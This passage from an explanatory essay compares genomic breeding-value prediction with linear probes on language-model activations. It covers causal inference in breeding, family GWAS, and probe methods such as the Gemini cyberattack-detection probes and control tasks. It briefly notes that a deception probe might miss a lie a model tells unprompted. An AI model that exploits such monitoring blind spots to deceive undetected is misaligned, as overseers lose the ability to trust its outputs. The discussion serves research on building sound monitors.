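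Identifying all the causal variants is difficult in farm animals. *Dimensionality of genomic information and its impact on genome-wide associations*, a simulation study, concludes that once a GWAS has more animals than the population has independent segments, adding more animals does little to locate the causal variants more precisely.

### Machine learning against GBLUP

Machine learning might avoid the problem by automatically identifying which variants matter. Yang and colleagues tried two methods on the same simulated animals. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which groups animals by their genotypes at one position after another. Support vector regression, in the form they used, predicts from the similarity between animals, as GBLUP does, but with a nonlinear measure of similarity that can capture interactions between genes.

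Support vector regression and the random forest both did worse than GBLUP. With markers alone, they reached 0.72 and 0.50, respectively. Adding the causal variants improved support vector regression very slightly and the random forest not at all.

Overfitting was part of the problem. At a heritability of 0.25, even perfect breeding values would correlate at only 0.5 with the trait records. The random forest's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the records of the training animals, so the forest had mostly fitted noise. The correlation was 0.81 for support vector regression and 0.66 for GBLUP with a separate term for causal variants.

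The test favoured GBLUP, however, because all the simulated genes acted additively. In real data, random forests have often predicted trait records about as well as GBLUP. Yang and colleagues cite a pig study in which a random forest did better for litter size, a trait that probably involves a lot of interaction between genes. The extra flexibility of random forests is less useful for predicting breeding values, which are additive by definition.

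### Adding evidence from the laboratory

Causal variants are hard to separate from their neighbours in association studies, but laboratory experiments can provide independent evidence. Researchers can measure which genes are active in the udder, which stretches of DNA are open to the proteins that switch genes on, and which variants are associated with differences in gene activity or DNA openness. Geneticists call this kind of information functional annotation.

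Alemu, Lopdell and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of genomic prediction accuracies in dairy cattle lactation traits*, tested this on about 91,000 New Zealand cows. They collected 32,595 variants supported by a GWAS, by gene activity or DNA packaging in the udder, or by a predicted change to a protein, and compared predictions from these with predictions from the same number of ordinary chip markers. None of the test cows had contributed to finding the variants. Accuracy rose by 2.97% for protein percentage and 1.76% for fat percentage, barely changed for milk volume and fat yield, and fell by 0.43% for protein yield. These are relative changes, so the largest gain was about 0.02 on an accuracy of 0.72.

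Alemu and colleagues split the cows at random, so kinship helped both sets of markers and may have hidden some of the value of the functional variants. But Cai, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Mammary gland multi-omics data reveals new genetic insights into milk production traits*, also found little improvement. They combined nine kinds of evidence from the udder, including gene activity and chemical marks on DNA, with data on 23,566 Holstein bulls. Their new panel of 624,000 variants improved reliability by 0.22%.

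Results for heat tolerance look stronger. Xiang, Breen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating extensive functional annotations and multiomics of cattle enhances climate resilience prediction*, built a score called FAEMI, which estimates how likely each of 16 million variants is to affect cattle traits. They first estimated that probability from the records of 103,000 cattle, then predicted it from about 50 kinds of annotation. To test the score, they trained models on about 42,000 Holstein cows and predicted how much milk production falls in hot, humid weather among the daughters of about 4,200 bulls.

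Xiang and colleagues report that FAEMI improved accuracy by about 11%, but this figure compares predictions from the highest-scoring third of variants with predictions from the lowest-scoring third. A breeder would want to know how much the score adds to a model that already uses all the variants, and there the average gain was 7%, with a range of 3% to 11%. They measured accuracy here as the share of variance explained, which is a squared correlation, so a 7% gain means the correlation itself rose by about 3.4%. That is close to what Alemu and colleagues found for protein percentage.

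The score helped more with finding genes than with prediction. For one variant in *SERP2*, a gene linked to stress in cells, it raised the estimated probability of an effect on heat tolerance from 0.43 to 0.79. The score was less useful for prediction when built with a random forest than with ordinary linear regression.

Yuan, Gillon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of genomic selection models using whole genome sequence data*, found something similar for muscle traits in Belgian Blue cattle. They trained on 13,461 cows and predicted 3,047 younger ones. Their best model raised reliability by 4.2 percentage points over the official GBLUP evaluation. It used 1.7 million variants, chosen mainly for their likely function, and gave every variant a small effect and a few variants an additional one. But the same model did about as well when the variants were chosen without any biology, by removing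 near-duplicates, so most of the gain came from the denser data and the better model.

Yuan and colleagues also ran one of their Bayesian models twice on the same data. The two runs gave different estimates of how much of the genetic variance came from variants that alter proteins, yet their predictions were about equally accurate. A model can evidently use biological categories and predict well without consistently estimating how much each category matters.

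*Genomic prediction using mCADD scores as prior information in a mouse population* (2026) found a clearer benefit, using data on 835 mice and ten traits. The scores estimate how harmful a variant is likely to be. Choosing markers by their own scores didn't help, and using the scores as weights made little difference. Keeping the 40% of markers with the highest-scoring positions nearby improved accuracy for at least six traits, by between 0.014 for body weight at ten weeks and 0.094 for bone mineral density. A model trained on 835 animals has more to gain from dropping uninformative markers than one trained on tens of thousands.

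### Where biological knowledge pays

Knowing a causal variant helps most when the variant has a large effect and animals still differ in it. A deletion in the myostatin gene largely explains the bulging muscles of Belgian Blue cattle. Biologists understand this deletion well, but it no longer helps breeders choose between animals because the whole breed carries it.

*DGAT1* does vary, and it is among the best-understood genes in dairy cattle. It encodes an enzyme that carries out the last step in making triglycerides, the main fats in milk. A mutation called K232A changes one amino acid in the enzyme. Cows with one version of the gene produce less milk, but with a higher percentage of fat. Cai and colleagues found that the gene is more active in udders that are producing milk, and that chromosome 14, where it lies, accounts for 23.9% of the variance in fat percentage. The average chromosome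 accounts for about 3%.

It therefore helps to build the expectation of a large effect there into the model. But someone who knew everything about chromosome 14 and nothing about the other chromosomes would predict fat percentage with an accuracy of only about 0.5. The details of the mechanism add little for a breeder. In 2020 Fink and colleagues described "a new mechanism for a familiar mutation", in which K232A also changes how cells splice the gene's RNA. This better explained how the mutation works, but breeders could already estimate its effect from milk records.

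Biological knowledge also helps when a panel has few markers. Alemu and colleagues compared functional variants with equal numbers of random chip markers. They started with the 1,124 variants with the strongest GWAS evidence, then added other kinds. The table gives the relative change in accuracy.

| Trait | 1,124 variants | 6,416 | 11,996 | 15,932 | 32,595 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat percentage | +57.8% | +26.2% | +10.6% | +2.7% | +1.8% |
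| Protein percentage | +48.3% | +15.7% | +8.4% | +5.4% | +3.0% |
| Milk volume | +15.4% | +7.8% | +3.3% | +1.2% | +0.5% |
| Fat yield | +13.8% | +5.5% | +2.6% | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| Protein yield | +3.2% | +1.3% | −0.1% | −0.6% | −0.4% |

A thousand random markers leave many segments of the genome untracked, so the choice of markers matters a great deal. With 32,595 markers, random ones cover the genome almost as well as chosen ones. The gains are also largest for fat and protein percentage, which depend more on a few large effects.

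A panel of 15,932 functional variants predicted the two percentage traits slightly better than a standard panel twice its size, but it predicted protein yield less well. Alemu and colleagues warn that a custom chip could cost more than a standard one. Breeders also select for health, fertility and body shape, and a panel designed around milk may miss the variants that affect those traits.

Causal variants could plausibly improve predictions in distant populations, but there is less evidence for this. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, the model with a separate term for causal variants lost less accuracy than GBLUP over the next four generations when those variants explained 80% of the genetic variance. When they explained only 5%, the models lost accuracy at a similar rate. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work on milk traits in which annotation helped most when the training and test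 animals were distantly related. *Incorporating GO/KEGG Functional Annotations Improves the Accuracy and Stability of Genomic Prediction*, a study of beef cattle, also cites marked improvements across populations for particular carcass and milk traits. Johnsson's review, however, reports only minor gains when researchers added data from a large breed to help a small one.

Knowing a causal variant only partly solves the problem of applying one breed's predictions to another. The prediction no longer depends on a marker accompanying the same variant in both breeds, but the variant's effect can still differ between them, as that of *DGAT1* does between Montbéliardes and Normandes. A breeder who knows the gene still needs Normande records to weight it correctly for Normandes.

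## Must a predictor used for selection be causal?

Breeders don't need to know the causal variants, but a genomic score helps them only if the genome it summarises affects the trait. Choosing parents is an intervention because it changes the DNA of the next generation, and the breeder wants the trait to change as a result. Someone who only wants to predict an existing animal's performance can use any association between its DNA and that performance, whatever the cause.

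Valente, Morota and colleagues (2014), in *The causal meaning of genomic predictors and how it affects the construction*, point out that breeders speak of "genetic effects" but treat estimating them as an ordinary prediction problem, and choose between models by testing how well each one predicts withheld records. The published version (2015) concludes that breeders should build models primarily to identify causal genetic effects, even if those models do worse in such tests.

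### The causal diagram for selection

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. In the diagram for selection, inheritance is an arrow from the parent's genotype to the offspring's. A breeder who chooses the parent therefore changes the offspring's genotype. This improves the offspring's performance only if there is a second arrow, from the offspring's genotype to its performance.

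Suppose a trait isn't heritable, but all the cattle of one family do well because they live on the same good farm. Genetic markers identify the family, so a model can use them to predict correctly that other family members on that farm will do well. Breeding from these animals wouldn't improve the trait, because their calves would do no better than any others if they lived somewhere else.

Valente and colleagues express the difference in Judea Pearl's notation. E[y | G] is the expected performance of an animal observed to have genotype G. E[y | do(G)] is the expected performance if someone gave an animal genotype G and changed nothing else. If animals with genotype A average 2 units and animals with genotype B average 3, E[y | G] differs by one unit whatever the reason, but E[y | do(G)] differs by one unit only if the genotypes cause the whole difference.

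Breeders cannot set a calf's genotype exactly, because each parent passes on a random half of its DNA. Choosing a bull with genotype B raises the average trait value of his calves, though a particular calf may still turn out worse than one from the other bull. The breeder's choice still depends on how much choosing that bull would change the average.

### A better prediction that misleads the breeder

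Breeders often adjust one trait for another. A model of udder health may include milk production, for example, so that it compares cows with similar yields. The first simulation by Valente and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. They suggest thinking of it as a disease that is not heritable but affects milk yield, which is heritable. The breeder wants breeding values for the disease, and the diagram is

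genotype → milk yield ← disease

Genotype has no causal effect on the disease, so selection cannot make the disease rarer. Yet markers will predict the disease if the model adjusts for milk yield. Suppose two cows each gave 8,000 kg of milk, but one had the genes to give 9,000 kg and the other 8,000 kg. If the disease reduces yield, the cow with the better genes is more likely to have been ill, because she produced less than her genes allowed. Among cows with equal yields, better genes for milk are therefore associated with disease.

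Statisticians call milk yield a collider here because two arrows point to it. A collider creates an association between its causes only when someone compares cases in which it has the same value.

The false signal can be convincing. Suppose a cow's yield is her genetic merit for milk, minus the severity of her disease, plus luck, with the three parts independent and equally variable, and suppose markers reveal her genetic merit exactly. The best prediction of disease from markers and yield is then half her genetic merit minus half her yield, so merit gets as much weight as yield even though it is independent of disease.

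| Test | Model without milk yield | Model with milk yield |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual disease | 0 | 0.71 |
| Correlation between the genomic part of the prediction and disease adjusted for yield | 0 | 0.58 |

A breeder who trusted these tests would use the second model and choose the animals with the lowest genomic prediction for disease. These animals have the worst genes for milk, so yield would fall and the disease would be as common as before.

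Valente and colleagues found the same pattern in ten-fold cross-validation on 2,000 simulated animals with 320 markers. The model that adjusted for yield predicted the disease better and attributed a reasonable share of the disease's variation to genes. In a second simulation, they made the disease heritable too. The adjusted model again predicted the disease better in cross-validation, but its genomic predictions correlated less closely with the true genetic effects.

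Leaving a variable out can be even worse. In another of their simulations, the farms where beef cattle did best on one trait bought semen from the bulls with the best genes for a second trait, and those genes tended to be bad for the first. Calves on these farms therefore did well on the first trait despite having worse genes for it, and a model that ignored the farms attributed their performance to those genes. Its genomic predictions correlated negatively with the true genetic effects, so selecting on them would have made the trait worse. This model was less accurate at predicting the records themselves but much better at predicting deviations from the fixed part of the model, a test that seems more relevant to breeding.

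### Deciding what to adjust for

Cross-validation cannot show which variables belong in the model, so Valente and colleagues recommend choosing them by Pearl's back-door criterion. In a causal diagram, a back-door path connects genotype and trait and starts with an arrow pointing into the genotype, like the path through the bulls' genes and the farms' purchases. Under the criterion, a model should adjust for variables that block every back-door path, but not for anything that the genotype affects. The beef cattle model should therefore include the farm, and the disease model should leave out milk yield.

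The second rule also prevents adjustments that remove part of the effect the breeder wants. Suppose genes affect milk yield partly through udder size. Adjusting yield for udder size would then remove that part of their effect. In a simulation with this structure, the worse model again scored better in cross-validation.

Applying the criterion takes a little causal knowledge. To leave milk yield out of the disease model, a breeder only has to accept that yield is heritable, and does not need to know which genes are involved or whether the disease affects yield or the reverse. The breeder also needs to know how the data were produced. If farmers culled low-yielding cows before anyone recorded their diseases, the remaining records would contain the same false association as the adjusted model, even if the new model ignored yield.

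Sometimes the right model depends on the breeder's aim. A sow's genes affect her litter size, which affects each piglet's weaning weight, and she also passes genes for growth to the piglets. Adjusting for litter size isolates the effect of a piglet's own genes on its weight. A breeder who will fatten and sell the piglets may want only that effect, but one who will keep the females as sows also needs to know how large their litters will be.

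Routine dairy evaluations include terms for herd and season, as they should under the criterion when good herds use different bulls from other herds. Valente and colleagues accept that many existing models may satisfy the criterion by accident, but they complain that breeders seldom check.

### Calibration and inference

Daniel Gianola co-authored this paper but seems to take a different view in his 2021 essay, where he writes that "predictions can be calibrated empirically, but inferences cannot". A breeder can compare a predicted record with the real one, but can't check an estimate of heritability this way because nobody can observe heritability. Gianola prefers to treat heritability as a "regularization knob", a setting that controls how strongly the model shrinks its predictions, as λ does in GBLUP. He also praises cross-validation for showing breeders that bigger models were not always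 better.

The two positions overlap more than this suggests. Valente and colleagues also describe heritability as a regularization parameter when a model is only for prediction. Gianola mainly doubts inferences about the contributions of individual genes, which the 2015 argument does not require. In the same essay, he worries that students start analysing data before they have an elementary knowledge of causality.

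Cross-validation remains a source of tension because the disease model would pass Gianola's test. Its predictions of disease in existing cows are accurate, and a breeder could calibrate them perfectly without learning that selection would fail. One way to reconcile the positions is to use cross-validation only to compare models that estimate the same causal effect. A breeder would have to choose the covariates some other way, and could then use cross-validation to help choose between GBLUP and BayesB.

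Breeders can also calibrate predictions against the results of selection by breeding from high-scoring and low-scoring parents, raising the offspring together and comparing the two groups. The chicken experiment in the first section was such a test, although without genomic scores. The comparison can still mislead if breeders adjust the offspring's records for the wrong traits. Valente and colleagues show that adjusting the offspring's disease for their milk yield would bring back the false signal.

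### Non-causal signal in human scores

Non-causal signal is a practical problem in human genetics, because researchers cannot assign people to homes or partners. It has three main sources.

Population stratification occurs when groups differ both in their DNA and in the trait, for unrelated reasons. If people in one region eat better and grow taller, a variant that is more common there will be associated with height even if it has no effect on height. Researchers adjust for broad patterns of ancestry, but finer differences can remain.

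Parents' genes can also affect children through the home environment, which geneticists call an indirect genetic effect, or genetic nurture. A variant that leads parents to stay longer in education may change how they raise their children. The children often inherit the variant, so it predicts their schooling even if it has no effect in their own bodies.

Assortative mating means that people choose partners who resemble them. If tall people marry each other, their children tend to inherit height-increasing variants from both sides. Variants on different chromosomes then occur together, so the estimated effect of each one includes some of the others' effects.

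Young, Nehzati and colleagues (2022), in *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects*, put the sources together in one formula:

β = δ + (α_p + α_m)/2

Here β is the association that an ordinary study of unrelated people finds, and δ is the direct effect of a variant on the person who carries it. The terms α_p and α_m are the associations between the father's and mother's copies and the child's trait, after accounting for the child's own copies. They include all three kinds of non-causal signal. The sum is halved because, on average, an extra copy in a child goes with half an extra copy in each parent.

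Suppose a variant adds 10 days to a carrier's schooling, and each copy in a parent adds 5 days through the home environment. An ordinary study would find an effect of 10 + (5 + 5)/2 = 15 days, a third of which would not be direct. This ratio is realistic for education. *Evaluating indirect genetic effects of siblings using singletons* cites a meta-analysis in which parents' indirect effects were about half the size of the direct ones.

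### Random inheritance as a natural experiment

Each parent has two copies of a stretch of DNA and passes on one of them at random. Family income, region and ancestry do not affect which copy a child gets. Comparing siblings who inherited different copies is therefore similar to an experiment that assigned the copies at random. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, describe the copy that is not passed on as a perfect control, because only chance determined which copy the child inherited. Chromosomes also separate independently, so the comparison removes the associations between chromosomes that assortative mating creates.

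Researchers can compare siblings directly or compare children with what their parents could have passed on. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, studied 25 traits in about 178,000 siblings. If one sibling has two copies of a variant and the other has one, the family average is 1.5, and the analysis uses only the deviations of +0.5 and −0.5. Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026), in *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, used mother-father-child trios from a Norwegian study and adjusted for both parents' genotypes. In this table, heritability means the share of variation that common SNPs explain.

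| Study | Trait | Fall in variants' associations within families | Heritability, ordinary analysis | Heritability within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | Height | 10% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Howe and colleagues | Educational attainment | 47% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Corfield and colleagues | Height at age 7 | 11% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Corfield and colleagues | School tests at age 10 | 23% | 0.31 | 0.22 |

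Heritability falls by more than the associations because it depends on their squares. If every effect on educational attainment is 47% smaller, heritability should fall to 0.53², or 28%, of its original value, close to what Howe and colleagues found. The two education results may differ because years of schooling and test scores at age ten are different traits. Tan and colleagues also caution that Howe and colleagues included many poorly imputed variants, which may have affected the results.

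For most of the other traits, including body mass index and blood pressure, Howe and colleagues found little evidence of a difference between the ordinary and within-family estimates. Confounding can still affect correlations between traits. The genetic correlation between educational attainment and body mass index was −0.32 in the ordinary analysis but −0.05 within families, so most of that correlation probably wasn't due to direct effects.

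A uniform reduction would not matter much for selection because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Tan and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between direct effects and ordinary associations. It was below 1 for 27 of 30 traits, and 0.69 for educational attainment. Young and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.74 for education and 0.49 for cognitive ability. If variants were independent and the correlation were 0.69, even a perfectly estimated ordinary score would predict the part of the trait caused by people's own DNA with an accuracy of only about 0.69.

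Tan and colleagues think stratification is the likely main cause. Stratification adds a different error to each variant, whereas simple assortative mating inflates all the effects by about the same factor. The average correlation for educational attainment was only 0.55 in single cohorts. Combining the cohorts raised it to 0.69, as expected if each cohort had its own errors and some cancelled out.

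Family comparisons use only about half of the genetic variation, and in the Norwegian data their standard errors were 38% larger than in the ordinary analysis. Siblings can also influence each other. If an older sister's genes make her studious and she helps her brother with his homework, the difference between them understates the effect of her genes. *Evaluating indirect genetic effects of siblings using singletons* estimates that one sibling's influence on the other's education accounts for about a tenth of the total genetic association.

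Dairy evaluations contain similar evidence of a causal effect. Toghiani and colleagues found that genomic predictions for heifers did better than parent averages, and much of that improvement must have come from the alleles each heifer inherited by chance.

### The critics and the replies

In *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science* (2023), the sociologist Callie Burt argues that environmental effects inevitably "masquerade as genetic influences" in scores for social traits like education. Part of her case is what she calls downward causation, in which society treats people differently because of traits that their genes affect. If teachers neglected red-haired children, for example, variants for red hair would reduce schooling, and a comparison of siblings would count this as a direct genetic effect. The effect would be causal, but it would disappear if teachers changed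 their behaviour.

Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, makes a narrower criticism in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*. He accepts that prediction does not require causality and thinks this kind of confounding is negligible for most traits, but he objects to selling people scores for IQ. He cites a study in which a score explained 12% of the variation in educational attainment, but only 5% once the model included the parents' education. That comparison probably overstates the confounding, because parents' education also reflects genes they passed on to the child. The sibling results don't have this problem and still show a large reduction for education.

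Raben and colleagues defend the scores by testing them on siblings. In pairs where only one sibling had a disease and only one had a very high score, the affected sibling was the one with the high score 70–90% of the time for several diseases. Two of the four researchers were affiliated with Genomic Prediction, a genetic testing company, but their results are consistent with those of Howe and colleagues, who found only a small reduction for height and little change for most clinical traits. Success with height and heart disease, however, does not answer a criticism of scores for education and IQ.

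The Norwegian data provide more direct evidence on education. On average, a child's score should equal the average of the parents' scores. Corfield and colleagues selected 3,227 children in the top tenth for school achievement and found that their scores for educational attainment were higher than their parents' average. Their siblings, who were not selected for achievement, showed no such excess, though there were only 535 of them. Stratification cannot explain the high achievers' excess, so the score must contain some direct genetic signal. The same test found no clear signal for sleep duration or depressive symptoms.

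Confounding may not affect every social trait, either. For choice of field of study, *Genetic associations with educational fields* found no significant difference between direct effects and ordinary associations. But its best score explained only about 0.5% of the variation, so a difference would be hard to detect.

Burt is right that an ordinary score for education is a poor measure of genetic propensity, but whether that matters depends on how the score is used. A researcher predicting schooling in the same population can benefit from the non-causal signal, though that signal may disappear in a population with a different environment. Parents choosing between embryos are choosing between siblings, so only the direct effects can help them. Tan and colleagues built scores from direct effects alone, and these predicted 24 traits in new samples with little loss of accuracy within families.

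### Selecting a genome and editing a gene

Even a perfect family comparison does not identify the causal variant. Children inherit DNA in long stretches, so the direct effect of a marker includes the effects of neighbouring variants on the same chromosome. The comparison measures the effect of inheriting one version of the stretch instead of the other.

A breeder can select on a marker that does not cause the trait. The T in the first section's example does not affect milk yield, but breeding from a bull that carries it still raises his daughters' average yield, because they inherit the causal mutation along with it. A gene editor would be wrong to rely on the marker's weight, because changing the T alone would not change yield. A breeder can rely on it because the bull passes on the whole stretch of DNA.

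Selection therefore requires that the genome as a whole causally affect the trait, but breeders don't need to know which genes produce the effect or how. They do need some causal knowledge, mostly about their data, such as which farms bought which bulls and which traits are heritable. Mechanism becomes important when someone wants to change one part, such as a DNA letter or an activation in a neural network, and leave the rest alone.

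## How closely does a linear probe resemble a genomic breeding value?

A linear probe and a genomic breeding value have almost the same formula, and researchers fit them in almost the same way. They differ mainly in their inputs. A calf has her markers before she has any traits, whereas a network computes its activations from the text the probe has to classify.

### How researchers train a probe

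Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They collected prompts labelled as attacks or harmless and ran each one through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. At one layer near the middle of the network, they recorded the activations for every token (a fragment of text). If a prompt has n tokens, and xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, the linear probe's score is

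score = (1/n) Σ w′xⱼ + b

Here w contains one weight for each activation and b is a constant. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability that the prompt is an attack. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the total loss over all prompts. The loss for each prompt is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so a real attack adds 0.11 to the total if its probability is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1.

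This probe averages over all the tokens, but a probe can also use only the last one. EleutherAI, a research group, found that averaging worked better on one collection of datasets and the last token on another, so researchers have to try both.

A layer often has thousands of activations, while a researcher may have only a few hundred labelled prompts. Many sets of weights can then separate the training prompts perfectly, just as many sets of marker effects fit 1,000 records. Both fields usually deal with this by penalizing the squared weights, as in ridge regression. Breeders calculate the penalty from the heritability, while probe builders usually choose it by trial and error. EleutherAI used cross-validation on 80% of the data to compare four penalty strengths, then tested the result on the other 20%.

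A simpler method takes the average activations for each class and uses the difference as the weights. *The Story So Far*, a plain-language guide to these techniques, gives the example of an AI with three neurons whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the topic is cats. If they average 0.2, 0 and 0.35 for other topics, the weights are 0.6, 0 and 0. The third neuron does not affect the score because it is equally active whatever the topic. An average cat text scores 0.48 and an average other text 0.12, so the midpoint, 0.30, is a natural threshold.

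If the two classes are equally large and their labels are +1 and −1, the difference of means gives the same direction as SNP-BLUP with an extremely strong ridge penalty. As the penalty λₘ grows, the SNP-BLUP solution (W′W + λₘI)⁻¹W′y approaches W′y/λₘ, and W′y is proportional to the difference between the class means. The difference of means ignores correlations between activations, so two activations that duplicate each other both get full weight.

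The last step is to choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms on the validation prompts, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

### The comparison term by term

| Role | Genomic breeding value | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
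| Inputs | Marker codes (0, 1 or 2) | Activations at one layer |
| What the model learns from | Trait records | Labels |
| Training cases | Reference population | Training prompts |
| Similarity between cases | Kinship, measured by G | Similarity of the prompts' activations |
| Fitted values | Marker effects | Probe weights |
| Why non-causal inputs help | Linkage disequilibrium | Correlations between activations |
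| Decision | Breed from the top-ranked animals | Act on prompts above the threshold |

This matching of terms is the author's own, and published comparisons are looser. Raben and colleagues compare genomic prediction to machine learning in general. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares breeding to the training of a whole AI model, because developers choose the training text much as breeders choose their animals' surroundings. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, has combined the two fields without comparing them. It trained a probe on the activations of Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, to predict whether a genetic variant causes disease.

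The row on kinship is more than a loose analogy. In GBLUP, each training animal's weight is the gap between its record and its own predicted value, divided by λ. In the earlier worked example, animal A had a record of 2 and a predicted value of 4/3, so with a λ of 2 its weight was 1/3. A logistic probe with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights has the same structure:

score = (1/λ) Σ (ℓᵢ − pᵢ)(xᵢ′x) + b

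The label ℓᵢ is 1 if training prompt i is an attack and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the probe's estimate of the probability that it is an attack, and xᵢ′x measures how similar its activations are to those of the new prompt. A new prompt scores highly if it resembles the training attacks, especially those that were hard for the probe to classify.

Probes can therefore benefit from relatives in the training set, as GBLUP does. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) describes a data set of 200 species, made up of 100 identical descendants from each of two ancestors, which has an effective sample size of two. Likewise, a researcher who writes two prompt templates and fills each with 100 names has 200 prompts but little more than two independent examples. If a random split puts prompts from each template in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by detecting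 the template.

Keeping identical prompts out of the test set does not solve this, because near-copies can remain. Kramár and colleagues went further and chose test sets that all differed in kind from the training data, for example by using much longer prompts. Breeders do something similar when they test a model on a later generation or another breed.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A cow's milk yield cannot change her DNA. Her genome can still be associated with yield for other reasons, such as a family living on a good farm, but an effect of the trait on the genome is not one of them. With a probe, the text usually influences both sides of the prediction:

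activations ← text → label

A label such as "asks for malware" describes the text, and the model computes its activations from the same text. The probe may therefore be detecting a word that a simple search could find. That may be enough to filter harmful prompts, as long as attackers keep using the word.

It is a bigger problem when the researcher wants to learn something about the model itself. Suppose they collect deceptive answers by telling the model to lie and honest ones by telling it to be truthful. A probe could separate the two sets perfectly by detecting the instruction, and would then miss a lie that the model told without being told to.

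AI researchers also have no equivalent of the random inheritance that makes sibling comparisons informative, because nothing randomizes activations. A researcher can randomly assign instructions to prompts to measure how an instruction affects the output, but each instruction changes thousands of activations at once, so the experiment does not show which of them matter.

AI researchers have an easier job in other ways. A heifer takes about two years to produce a milk record, while a model can answer thousands of new prompts in an afternoon. Researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, or rerun a prompt with edited activations, which tests causation directly. Their data are also more complete. A SNP chip misses most causal variants, but in a standard language model, the activations at one layer, taken across all the tokens, contain everything that the later layers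 receive. Any fact about the text that the later layers depend on must therefore be in those activations, although a weighted sum may not be able to extract it.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning to assign the labels itself, even if the network does little to compute them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 grammatical categories, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its category.

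They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task. Both memorised a lot, but the small network was much better at it, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's representations already encoded the grammar.

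Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do well because it makes the identity of each word easier to read.

A breeder could run a similar test by replacing each half-sib family's trait records with a single random number. GBLUP would predict a new calf's family number fairly well, because the markers show which family the calf belongs to.

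*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises the control task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same category. The best solution to the task is pure memorisation, so it may be too unlike language for a fair comparison.

Researchers still use control tasks, now adapted to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis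 beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. Position cannot explain the difference, which makes this similar to a comparison within families, but the states were not assigned at random as genes are among siblings.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. If every deceptive statement in the data contained the word "honestly", a probe that detected this word would do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective without detecting deception. A control task measures how much a probe can memorise, and researchers need other tests to find out what the probe is detecting.

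### Reading the tree of life from a DNA model

A dispute about Evo 2 shows how hard it can be to rule out a simple explanation. The Arc Institute trained the model on more than 9 trillion letters of DNA and RNA to predict the next letter in a sequence. Goodfire then reported that the model's activations contain the evolutionary tree of bacteria.

In *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), Goodfire averaged the model's layer 24 activations over several stretches of the genome for each of more than 2,400 species. It linked each species to those with the most similar activations and measured the distance between any two species along these links. These distances had a correlation of 0.78 with evolutionary distance. Training a linear projection to reproduce evolutionary distances, which is much like training a probe, raised the correlation to 0.98, even for branches of the evolutionary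 tree left out of training.

In an online discussion, one writer suggested that Evo 2 had to represent evolutionary relationships to predict DNA well. A critic replied that sequence similarity might be enough. Suppose two species split recently and differ at 10 of 1,000 positions, while a third split off earlier and differs from both at 100. Counting the differences recovers the tree without any AI model. Activations that were merely similar for similar DNA would also recover it.

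Averaging over stretches of the genome makes a direct letter-by-letter comparison impossible, but another participant pointed out that it preserves genome-wide features that related species tend to share, such as how often each short string of letters occurs. The writer answered that the tree's compact structure in the activations suggested that the model used it. The critic thought this was weak evidence, because the same structure could appear in a model that made no use of evolution. The critic compared this to a video game, where a probe on the computer's memory might detect whether the player is tired even though nothing in the game's code calculates tiredness.

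*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* tried to reproduce the result on 2,458 species and found the same pattern, but much weaker, with correlations of 0.379 along the links and 0.504 after training a projection. The most likely reason it gives is a different selection of species. The 0.504 was measured on the same species used to train the projection, which would normally make the result look better and so makes the gap from Goodfire's 0.98 more striking.

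Comparing probes with simple letter counts would help to settle the argument. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, did this for 57 other classification tasks, such as recognising the stretches of DNA that switch genes on. They trained one classifier on counts of each six-letter string and another on a DNA model's activations. When the model was a smaller version of Evo 2, the classifier trained on counts did better on 52 of the 57 tasks. Adding that model's activations to the counts improved results on only eight tasks and made the average result worse.

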